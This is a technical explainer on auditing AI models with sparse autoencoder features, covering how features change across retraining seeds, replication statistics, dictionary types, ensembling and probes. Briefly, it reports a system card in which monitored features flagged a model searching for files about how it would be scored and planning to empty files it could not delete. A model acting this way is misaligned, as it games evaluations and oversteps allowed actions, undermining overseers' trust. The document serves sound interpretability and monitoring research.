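# Auditing AI models when learned features are unstable: replicated features, pooled dictionaries and supervised probes

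## What dictionary features and probes are, and why retraining changes the features

Auditors search AI models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, usually before release. Most audits examine what the model writes and does. Some auditors also examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, because a model could behave well in tests and still have a hidden problem. A standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks operate internally, is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of components called features. People can describe many of these features in a few words, which makes them attractive as evidence. But when researchers retrain the same sparse autoencoder, changing only the random numbers from which training starts, they get a partly different set of features.

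Suppose an auditor studies a customer-service model this way and finds a feature that is active mostly where the model leaves out something the customer would want to know. The auditor labels it "withholding information from the user" and reports that it is active in several conversations about refunds. To check the finding, a colleague retrains the sparse autoencoder and searches the new features, but none of them match. The closest one is active on confidentiality clauses in contracts. The audited model and its behavior toward customers have not changed, but the colleague cannot reproduce the auditor's evidence.

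That example is invented, but auditors do rely on features of this kind. The April 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used its features to monitor the model during training. The system flagged any transcript on which a chosen feature's activity was above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model, which had no tool for deleting files, planned to empty them instead.

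### Activations, features and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that researchers often use, each activation has 512 entries.

Individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than an activation has entries by assigning them overlapping directions in activation space. If that is right, each activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, and the task is to recover that set. Neuroscientists worked on the same mathematical problem in the 1990s, when they broke natural images into sparse components and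 compared these with cell activity in the visual cortex.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list from a large sample of activations, without any labels. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer vector *f*, most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. In its classic form, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ), where f = ReLU(Ex + e) and x̂ = Df + d.

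*E* and *D* are the encoder and decoder matrices, *e* and *d* are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the entries of *f*, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Each of the *m* entries of *f*, together with its column of *D*, is one feature. The column gives the feature's direction in activation space, and the entry gives its strength on a particular input. The *m* features of a trained SAE make up its dictionary. Designers usually fix every column of *D* at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making *f* sparser.

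The penalty also makes features activate too weakly, even where they clearly apply. TopK dictionaries avoid this by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the *k* largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. Other variants, such as Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries, learn when each feature should count as active. The choice of variant substantially affects reproducibility.

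Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should find, so the features are labelled afterwards. A person or a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description. Researchers can then score the description by giving it to a language model and checking how well that model predicts which new passages activate the feature. A label like "withholding information from the user" is therefore a hypothesis about the feature, based on the passages the researchers sampled.

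A supervised probe works in the opposite direction. The auditor starts with a property, collects examples that have it and examples that lack it, records the model's activations on both, and fits a simple classifier to tell them apart. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Here *w* is a single direction in activation space, *w·x* measures how far the activation points along it, *b* is a threshold and *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present. With a fixed set of examples and the usual penalty on the size of *w*, this fitting problem has exactly one best solution, so a properly run fit gives the same result whatever the random seed. A different set of examples will give a somewhat different *w*. The probe is trained to detect only the property that the labels mark.

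### Detecting a known problem and discovering an unknown one

That last limitation matters because an audit can involve two quite different jobs.

In detection, the auditor can name the problem in advance and label examples of it. For example, the auditor may want to detect when the model represents its situation as a test, or when it states something that it represents as false. Most of the monitoring in the Mythos Preview system card is detection. Anthropic first listed concepts, including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and awareness of being evaluated, and then used pairs of contrasting texts to find the corresponding dictionary features. An auditor who has such pairs could train a probe on them directly, and dictionary features have mostly failed to beat probes at detection.

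Discovery means searching for a problem that nobody has identified yet, so there are no labeled examples to train a probe on. Anthropic tested this in its 2025 work on auditing models for hidden objectives. In what is called an auditing game, researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and four teams who did not know the goal investigated the model using various techniques, including SAEs. A team in that position cannot train a probe for the goal, but a dictionary at least gives it a list of candidate concepts to read through.

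Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. They describe SAEs as designed for exploring which features exist, and supervised methods such as probes as more direct once the concept of interest is settled. In practice the two tasks overlap. Anthropic's team added features to its list after noticing them in individual transcripts, so some of the work that began as discovery became detection.

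Instability harms discovery more than detection, because in discovery the feature may be the only reason anyone suspected a problem. In detection, an auditor with labelled examples can measure the error rate of whichever feature the latest dictionary provides and replace that feature if it does badly.

### How many features come back

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, ICLR 2026; first released January 2025) reports the central experiment on how retraining changes the features. Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries on the same activations of the same model, in the same order, and varied only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights.

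Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may match feature 30,000 in another. To compare two dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in the first with one in the second using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing between two lists. They looked for the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions align that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They computed one pairing from the encoder directions and another from the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

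About 30% of features were shared between two seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, compared with 42% in a dictionary of 32,768 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. The threshold of 0.7 is a choice, but it is less arbitrary because the similarities fell into two groups, close matches and largely unrelated pairs. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, used a looser count that ignored the threshold and required only that the two pairings agree. Even by that count, over 30% of features in a 131,000-feature dictionary had no counterpart.

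The share of features without a counterpart falls slowly as more dictionaries are trained. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia 160M and found that about 35% of the features in a given dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted their data levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would stay unmatched even with several more runs, though nine seeds is a small sample to extrapolate from.

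Unmatched features have worse descriptions on average than shared ones, but many are easy to interpret. One feature in the first dictionary was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Using its description, a language model picked out the right passages about 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The feature's assigned partner in the second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on short strings of characters inside longer, often non-English words. The most frequently active features had counterparts in all eight other dictionaries and the rarest had none, although the pattern between those extremes was uneven. A feature for withholding information from users is probably rare in the general web text on which researchers train most dictionaries, which would make it less likely to reappear in a retrained dictionary.

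### How the overlap depends on the dictionary

The 30% figure varies with the dictionary's design, its training and the layer it is trained on. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they made the dictionary larger or allowed more features to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, ReLU and Gated dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones.

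The last result helps to explain a seemingly contradictory finding by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025). In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they compared ReLU dictionaries of equal size on GPT-2 and found a close match for 94% of features. Their matching rule was also easier to satisfy, because it used only decoder directions and let several features share one match. But Paulo and Belrose found almost no change in their own results when they let features share a match, so the type of dictionary probably accounts for much of the gap. An auditor can't solve the problem simply by going back to ReLU dictionaries, because the field moved to newer types for their better reconstruction of activations at the same sparsity.

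At the other end of the range, Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied the same strict rule across three seeds to TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M and found that fewer than 2% of features were shared. When they added a small penalty on the size of the encoder weights, the share rose to about 35% of the features still in use. But the penalty also switched off roughly 90% of the dictionary, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384 features in the setting they examined most closely. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the gain comes from reaching a more suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary dictionary of about 1,500 features might have learned something similar, but they did not test this.

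The percentage of features that reappear means little without the model, the dictionary's size and type, and the matching rule. Agreement on a feature is also weaker evidence when two dictionaries started from the same seed than when they are independent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its widely used public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

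### Why the seed matters

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the shape of the loss. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and settles where no small step lowers it further. A probe's loss has only one such place, but an SAE's has many, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. TopK may make this worse because its encoder is discontinuous, so a tiny change in an activation can push one feature out of the top *k* and bring in another. Even so, Paulo and Belrose had expected SAEs trained from different starting weights to share more features than they did.

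A second explanation is that different sets of directions can describe the same activations equally well, just as any two lines that cross on a sheet of paper can be used to give the position of every point on it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) presents evidence that much seed dependence arises this way, with different dictionaries covering the same small region of activation space but dividing it along different axes. Barez and colleagues point out that, in the theory of dictionary learning, training can in principle recover the true directions when they are nearly at right angles to one another. When many of them overlap, as they probably do in large language models, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and the data alone are not enough to determine which is correct.

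### Why size matters too

Retraining with a larger dictionary also changes how broad or narrow the features are. In a 2023 example of feature splitting, researchers at Anthropic found that a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. In a related problem called absorption, a broad feature survives but no longer activates on some of the cases it should cover. A feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a narrower feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. The sparsity objective rewards this because one feature is active instead of two. In the opening example, a larger dictionary might replace "withholding information from the user" with separate features for refunds and medical advice, or keep the general feature but leave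 it inactive on the refund conversations that worried the auditor.

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size using eight dictionaries on GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Some features improved it, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other features made the reconstruction worse when added because they duplicated what was already there, and worked only as replacements for existing features.

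Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features cover everything, but a blue square activates two of them at once. A dictionary with room for nine features can give each combination its own, so that only one is active at a time. This is sparser and therefore scores better, even though "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square". To test whether real dictionaries do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. The smaller SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large enough dictionary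 would find the model's basic concepts. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

### Four answers

An auditor can respond in four ways when a feature does not reappear in a retrained dictionary. The first is to trust only features that have a close match in independently trained dictionaries. The second is to train several dictionaries and pool their features, so that a concept missed in one run can still be found in another. The third is to train a supervised probe on labelled examples of the behaviour being investigated, instead of using a dictionary. The fourth is to treat the unstable feature as a lead and report a finding only after other evidence, such as an experiment on the model's behaviour, confirms it.

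## The case for counting only features that reappear across retraining

The strictest response to unstable features is to report a feature only if it also appears in independently trained dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) give the main argument for this in *Position*. They want researchers to judge every dictionary by how well separate training runs agree on its features, as well as by how closely it reconstructs activations. They also think high agreement is already achievable with the right type of dictionary and settings.

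Song and colleagues argue that stable features save work, because thousands of features have to be labelled again if the next dictionary contains different ones. They also argue that stability helps outsiders decide which features to trust. A developer may train a dictionary on private data and publish only the features and their labels, so outsiders cannot read the passages behind a label. They can still consider how many runs a feature appeared in, because one that keeps coming back is unlikely to be an accident of one run's starting weights. Song and colleagues add that popular techniques already assume stable features. Researchers who strengthen a feature to change a model's behaviour, or use one to make the model forget something, treat that feature as a well-defined part of the model.

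Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration. For stronger claims, including those made in safety verification, they want researchers to define how much stability is enough and check that the features have it. Some researchers object that individual features matter less than the larger mechanisms they form. Song and colleagues reply that a mechanism described in terms of features is suspect if those features change from run to run.

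They ask researchers to publish a score for the whole dictionary, ideally broken down by how often features are active. They do not propose discarding every feature that lacks a match. An auditor who counts only replicated features goes further by applying the standard to each feature individually, which takes many more training runs.

### Two measures of agreement

Song and colleagues match the features of two dictionaries by running the Hungarian algorithm on the decoder directions, then average the similarity of the resulting pairs. They call this average the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries *D* and *D′* with *m* features each,

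PW-MCC = (1/m) · max over π of Σᵢ |cos(Dᵢ, D′π(i))|.

Here *Dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and the one-to-one pairing π matches feature *i* with feature π(*i*). The score is 1 if both dictionaries contain the same directions, even in a different order.

PW-MCC is an average, so a value of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that 80% of pairs are identical and the rest unrelated. It could also mean that only a third of the pairs reach 0.7, if that third match perfectly and the others fall just short. The formula also ignores sign, so it counts a feature pointing in exactly the opposite direction as a perfect match. That is questionable for the usual dictionaries, whose feature strengths cannot go below zero, because opposite features are then active on different inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that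 trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite features.

Reappearance probability describes a single feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates it by training one reference dictionary and *N* others that differ only in the seed. If *X* of the *N* contain a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference feature, the estimate is

p̂ = X / N.

The main experiment used 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, which gives *N* = 95. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs and about 10% in at most 5%. For the remaining 38%, whether a feature reappears depends heavily on which dictionaries the auditor trains. This matching rule allowed several reference features to share one match, but a one-to-one pairing produced almost the same set of matched features.

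A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so chance matches should be rare. The threshold is still loose, since two features that each match the reference could be at right angles to each other.

There is some evidence that these matches are meaningful. Song and colleagues had a language model label both features in a pair and rate how similar the labels were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a feature similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and pairs below about 0.11 scored 1.7, although each average covers only 20 pairs. A control experiment in *Unstable Features* is more persuasive. Dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced almost no features that reappeared reliably, yet automatically written labels could still score well, so someone relying on the labels alone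 could have mistaken those features for real findings.

### How many retrainings a claim needs

Suppose the auditor from the earlier example retrains the dictionary ten times, and nine of the ten contain a match for "withholding information from the user". The original dictionary does not count as another success, because the auditor chose the feature from it. The estimate is 0.9, but ten runs leave a wide margin. One standard way to calculate that margin is the Wilson interval, a range of true probabilities that fit the count:

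[p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

With p̂ = 0.9 and *N* = 10, this gives 0.79 ± 0.19, or roughly 0.60 to 0.98. The feature might therefore reappear in almost every dictionary or in only three out of five.

Now suppose the auditor wants to say with 95% confidence that the feature reappears at least 95% of the time. If the true probability were exactly 0.95, the probability of a match in all *N* retrainings would be 0.95ᴺ. This first drops below 0.05 at *N* = 59, so the claim needs 59 retrainings without a miss, or 93 with one miss. Even a feature that truly reappears 98% of the time has only about a 30% chance of matching in all 59.

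Weaker claims need far fewer retrainings. Five matches in five retrainings are enough to show that a feature comes back more often than not, which may be all an auditor needs to rule out an accident of one seed. But many studies use fewer runs. Song and colleagues trained three dictionaries per setting on Pythia-160M and two on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. So few runs are reasonable for estimating an average over thousands of features, but they can't show much about any one of them. A Pythia feature matched in both other runs could still have a reappearance probability as low as 0.22.

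One batch of retrained dictionaries can test every feature in the original, so the retraining doesn't have to be repeated for each feature, but it still takes a lot of compute. *Unstable Features* trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, each for a billion tokens, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Even with that many runs, a feature with matches in 91 of the 95 others counts as stable although the Wilson interval for its match rate runs from about 0.90 to 0.98.

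### Why separate runs could agree at all

A dictionary has many more directions than an activation has entries, so without a limit on the number of active features there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the same activation. With a strict enough limit, only one may remain. The exact requirement is called the spark condition. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set that some weighted sum, with weights that are not all zero, cancels to nothing. If at most *k* features are active at once, the condition is

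spark(D) > 2k.

To prove this, suppose two sets of strengths, *f* and *g*, each with at most *k* nonzero entries, rebuild the same activation, so that *Df* = *Dg*. Then *D*(*f* − *g*) = 0. The difference *f* − *g* has at most 2*k* nonzero entries. If *f* and *g* differed, *f* − *g* would combine at most 2*k* directions into zero, which the spark condition rules out.

Consider three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. No two are parallel, but the middle arrow is the sum of the other two, so the spark is 3. With one active feature, the spark only has to exceed 2, so every point on one of the three lines has a single description. With two active features, it would have to exceed 4. Because it doesn't, the middle arrow can be described either as itself or as the sum of the other two.

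So far, only the feature strengths are settled, and only for a dictionary the auditor already has. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the data can also determine the dictionary. If the true directions satisfy the spark condition and the sample covers enough combinations of features, any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the sample with *k* features at a time must have the same directions, apart from their order and scale. Under these conditions, two perfect training runs would have to produce the same directions, with the same exceptions for order and scale.

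Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes a dictionary towards these conditions because it caps the number of active features and reduces the reconstruction error. They also show that the spark condition follows if the encoder can recover every set of strengths from the activation that set produces. An encoder gives one output per input, so if two sets of strengths produced the same activation, it could not recover both. In a test on artificial data, each activation had 8 entries and combined 3 of 16 known features. TopK directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for ReLU.

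### Which assumptions real models break

The assumption of perfect reconstruction fails most obviously. *Unstable Features* reports that a TopK dictionary with 64 active features leaves about 11% of the variation in GPT-2's activations unexplained. This matters because the spark condition concerns only exact cancellation. Randomly chosen directions satisfy it almost surely as long as 2*k* is no larger than the number of entries in an activation. But if some combination of 2*k* directions nearly cancels, two different sets of features can rebuild an activation almost equally well, and there is no firm basis for choosing between them when some error is allowed.

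Nelson and colleagues therefore work with a stronger requirement, the restricted isometry property. For every sparse *f*, the squared length of *Df* must stay close to the squared length of *f*:

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖².

A small δ means that no sparse combination comes close to cancelling. The opposing pairs in trained dictionaries are a problem because two opposite features with equal strengths cancel. A dictionary with an exactly opposite pair has a spark of 2 and fails even the weaker condition for every *k*.

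Training sets are also far smaller than the sample in Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* features from *m*. For 16,384 features with 20 active, that is about 10¹³³ activations, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. The theorem does not show that so many are necessary, and in the artificial test above, TopK did well with 50,000 examples although the formula gives 940,800. But the theorem provides no guarantee at the sample sizes auditors use.

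An SAE's encoder also introduces error. Finding the best sparse description of an activation is a hard search problem, but the encoder uses only a single multiplication followed by a simple cut-off. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Beyond SAEs*, using artificial data with 3,072 known features. The directions in their TopK dictionary matched the true ones almost exactly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but the feature strengths had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true strengths. When they kept the dictionary and searched for the best strengths separately for each activation, the correlation rose to 0.95.

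This gap matters for audits because PW-MCC and reappearance probability compare only decoder directions. Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable feature activity. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs activations just as accurately but activates different features on some inputs. A retrained dictionary could therefore contain the "withholding information" direction, but that feature could stay inactive on the refund conversations in the auditor's report. Paulo and Belrose partly guard against this by requiring the encoder directions to match too. An auditor can check more directly by running both dictionaries on those conversations.

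On artificial data, agreement between runs suggests that the features are real. Across the methods and conditions that Choi and colleagues tested, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Disagreement is weaker evidence that features are spurious. When Song and colleagues gave a TopK dictionary twice as many features as the data contained, it matched the true features well, at 0.95, but separate runs scored only 0.77 against each other. The spare capacity let each run settle on different, roughly equally good versions of the same features, so a missing match can mean that the dictionary was too large rather than that the feature was spurious.

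Separate runs can also reproduce the same incomplete set of features, since they share a training objective. Song and colleagues warn that a dictionary with too few active features per token may produce consistent features while missing much of what the model represents.

Some of these failures look fixable. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries without an encoder, instead searching for the best strengths for each activation before every update. In four tests on real vision and language models, agreement on directions was 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE types, and agreement on strengths was 35.9% higher. This supports Song and colleagues' view that much of the instability comes from the tools, although the search makes training take more computation.

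### Which types of dictionary agree most

The published comparisons seem to contradict one another. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries depend more on the seed than ReLU ones. Song and colleagues report the best agreement for TopK, around 0.80, and the worst for ReLU. *Unstable Features* reports that ReLU is the most stable type by a wide margin. The table's PW-MCC columns come from Song and colleagues and the GPT-2 columns from *Unstable Features*, for dictionaries with about 60 active features per token.

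| Dictionary type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B | Features in at least 95% of runs, GPT-2 | Features in at most 5% of runs, GPT-2 | Explained variance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| BatchTopK (*k* is an average over many tokens) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% | 9.7% | 0.892 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
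| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.833 |

The TopK results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues' 0.80 is an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% for a similar Pythia model is the share of features that pass a threshold on both encoder and decoder. In Song and colleagues' Pythia data, about 17% of pairs had a similarity below 0.58, and all of those would fail that threshold. Their dictionary also had half as many features as Paulo and Belrose's, and overlap falls as dictionaries grow. They trained it on the running total that passes from layer to layer, while Paulo and Belrose used the output of a single block. The GPT-2 experiment, which used the same dictionary size and part of the model as Song and colleagues did, found an average reappearance rate of 75%, which looks much closer to 0.80 than to 42%.

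Song and colleagues also chose their settings in a way that favors TopK. For each type, they tried six levels of sparsity and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, the best TopK setting was *k* = 20, the smallest they tried, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap rises as *k* gets smaller. So TopK can reach 0.80 when tuned for agreement, but it would probably score lower if tuned for reconstruction, which improves as *k* grows.

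The results for ReLU are harder to reconcile. Dead features, which are never active, probably explain a good part of the difference. Training has little or no effect on a dead feature, so nothing makes its direction match between runs, but PW-MCC includes it in the average. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU dictionaries had many features that were rarely or never active, and that these lowered the score. *Unstable Features* adds a term to the loss that revives dead features by training them on whatever the active ones fail to reconstruct. Jedryszek and Crook instead exclude features whose encoder and decoder directions have a similarity below 0.1. The ReLU recipes also differ in how they treat the length of decoder directions, and none of these studies compares the recipes on the same model. Choi and colleagues similarly complain that sizes, sparsity and training vary so much across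 stability research that the numbers are hard to compare.

Their artificial data suggest that the ranking of TopK and ReLU depends on scale. With 3,072 true features, the two recovered the directions equally well. With about 6,000, ReLU scored 0.97 and TopK 0.81, and with about 9,000, ReLU scored 0.78 and TopK 0.23. With about 12,000, both did badly. TopK won easily in Song and colleagues' test, which had 16 true features.

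On balance, the GPT-2 comparison deserves the most weight, because it holds dictionary size fixed and reports explained variance alongside stability. A ReLU dictionary with 91 active features explained about as much variance as a TopK dictionary with 32 (0.856 and 0.862). Of the ReLU features, 76% came back almost every time, compared with 62% for TopK, but an auditor using ReLU would have nearly three times as many active features to read on each token. JumpReLU may be a better compromise. At the same explained variance of 0.902, only 3.8% of its features almost never came back, compared with 11.8% for TopK, and it used 93 active features to TopK's 80. But these figures come from one layer of one small model, and JumpReLU did poorly in Song and colleagues' Pythia test, so an auditor would need to repeat the comparison on the model under audit. Longer training is not a full substitute for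 choosing the right dictionary type, because the share of TopK features that almost never came back levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens.

### Features that survive a change of size

So far, the dictionary size has been fixed. Changing it should be a harder test because of feature splitting, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) predict in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that many features should still reappear.

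They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of *M* "atomic" features, with at most *K* active at once, and that sparse combinations of the directions never come close to cancelling. A dictionary with room for only *m* of the *M* features can't learn them all. Their recovery principle says that, with suitable sparsity, it learns the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. More precisely, the dictionary recovers feature *i* if

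pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where *pᵢ* is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, *T*(*m*) is the sum of those shares for every feature outside the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m* or *M*.

In the earlier example of coloured shapes, a merged "blue square" feature does little to represent a red square or a blue circle. Separate features for colour and shape work better once the dictionary is large enough and can use enough features at a time. On this view, merged and split features are signs that a dictionary is too small or too sparse.

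The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of *m*. The theorem also assumes that every input has exactly *K* active features and that no feature is always accompanied by another, although a second theorem relaxes the second assumption for broad features and their subtypes.

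Experiments gave much better results than the theorem guarantees. Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. They then looked for features with a one-to-one match, at a similarity of 0.7, in every larger dictionary. Of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% had such matches for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron model. Matching features by when they were active, which addresses part of Nelson and colleagues' concern, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 4,096-feature dictionaries to be less sparse, with 128 active features instead of 32, the share fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

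They also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with a new seed. The two versions shared 91.8% of their features at a size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose found the same decline with size and concluded that dictionaries diverge as they grow. But the number of matched features in the Gemini dictionaries rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 features added about 14,300 matched features and about as many unmatched ones. An auditor who counts only replicated features would therefore get more of them from the larger dictionary, if there is a second one to check it against.

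Reproducibility alone proves little, since some methods give the same answer every time whether or not it means anything. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, returns the same directions each time it is run on the same data. Peng and colleagues therefore compared it with dictionaries by changing the data. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, whereas principal components matched in at most 15% of cases and usually in about 1%. A feature that reappears after a change of dictionary size or training text is stronger evidence than one that reappears only with a new seed, because a dictionary retrained at another size also starts from different random weights.

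Neither embedding model writes text, however, and each produces one vector per passage, whereas auditors usually study a model's activations token by token as it generates an answer. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such activations next. The older GPT-2 results from Leask and colleagues only partly fit the theory, because some features in their larger dictionaries merely replaced ones already in the smaller dictionaries.

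## The case for pooling several dictionaries

An auditor who retrains a dictionary to check one feature also gets thousands of features that the first dictionary lacked. Counting only replicated features discards these, although some may correspond to concepts that the first run missed. Pooling several dictionaries keeps them, which gives the auditor several chances to find a feature for a concept such as "withholding information from the user."

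### Two ways to combine dictionaries

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, borrow this idea from supervised learning, where a group of imperfect models often predicts better than any one of them. They define an ensemble as a weighted sum of reconstructions. Each reconstruction is already a sum of features, so adding reconstructions amounts to placing the dictionaries side by side. For eight dictionaries with weights α₁ to α₈,

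x̂ = Σⱼ αⱼ(Dⱼfⱼ + dⱼ) = [D₁ D₂ … D₈] · (α₁f₁, α₂f₂, …, α₈f₈) + Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ.

The combined dictionary contains every feature of all eight, duplicates included. Only the feature strengths change.

In naive bagging, the dictionaries differ only in their seeds and the ensemble averages their reconstructions, so each of eight dictionaries has a weight of 1/8. It is called naive because ordinary bagging also gives each model a different random sample of the data. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between dictionaries, but not the errors they all share. If the reconstruction of one dictionary varies from seed to seed with variance *V*, the average of *J* dictionaries has variance *V*/*J*. When all eight runs learn a feature, its copies add up to roughly the original strength, while a feature from a single run contributes an eighth of its usual strength. This weakens single-run features in the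 reconstruction, but an auditor searching for features can use their original strengths.

Boosting trains the dictionaries one after another. The first learns to rebuild the activations as usual, the second learns from whatever the first failed to rebuild, and so on:

r₁ = x, rⱼ₊₁ = rⱼ − x̂ⱼ,

where *x̂ⱼ* is dictionary *j*'s reconstruction of *rⱼ*. The ensemble adds up all the reconstructions. This discourages duplicates, because a concept that one dictionary captures well mostly disappears from the next one's training data. Later dictionaries tend to learn narrower features. On Pythia-160M, Gadgil and colleagues found a feature for programming words in general in the first dictionary, and one for specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java" in the last. Boosted dictionaries depend on one another, so an auditor can't count agreement between them as replication.

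### Eight dictionaries against one enlarged dictionary

A pool of eight dictionaries has eight times as many features as one, which could be an advantage in itself. Gadgil and colleagues therefore compared each ensemble to a single dictionary with the same total number of features. They used ReLU dictionaries on the one-layer research model GELU-1L, TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M and JumpReLU dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, and ran each experiment five times. To measure stability, they found each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in the other four runs, then averaged over features.

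| Measure and model | One ordinary dictionary | One enlarged dictionary | Bagging, eight dictionaries | Boosting, eight dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, GELU-1L | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Explained variance, Pythia-160M | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Stability, GELU-1L | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
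| Stability, Pythia-160M | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Stability, Gemma 2 2B | 0.581 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

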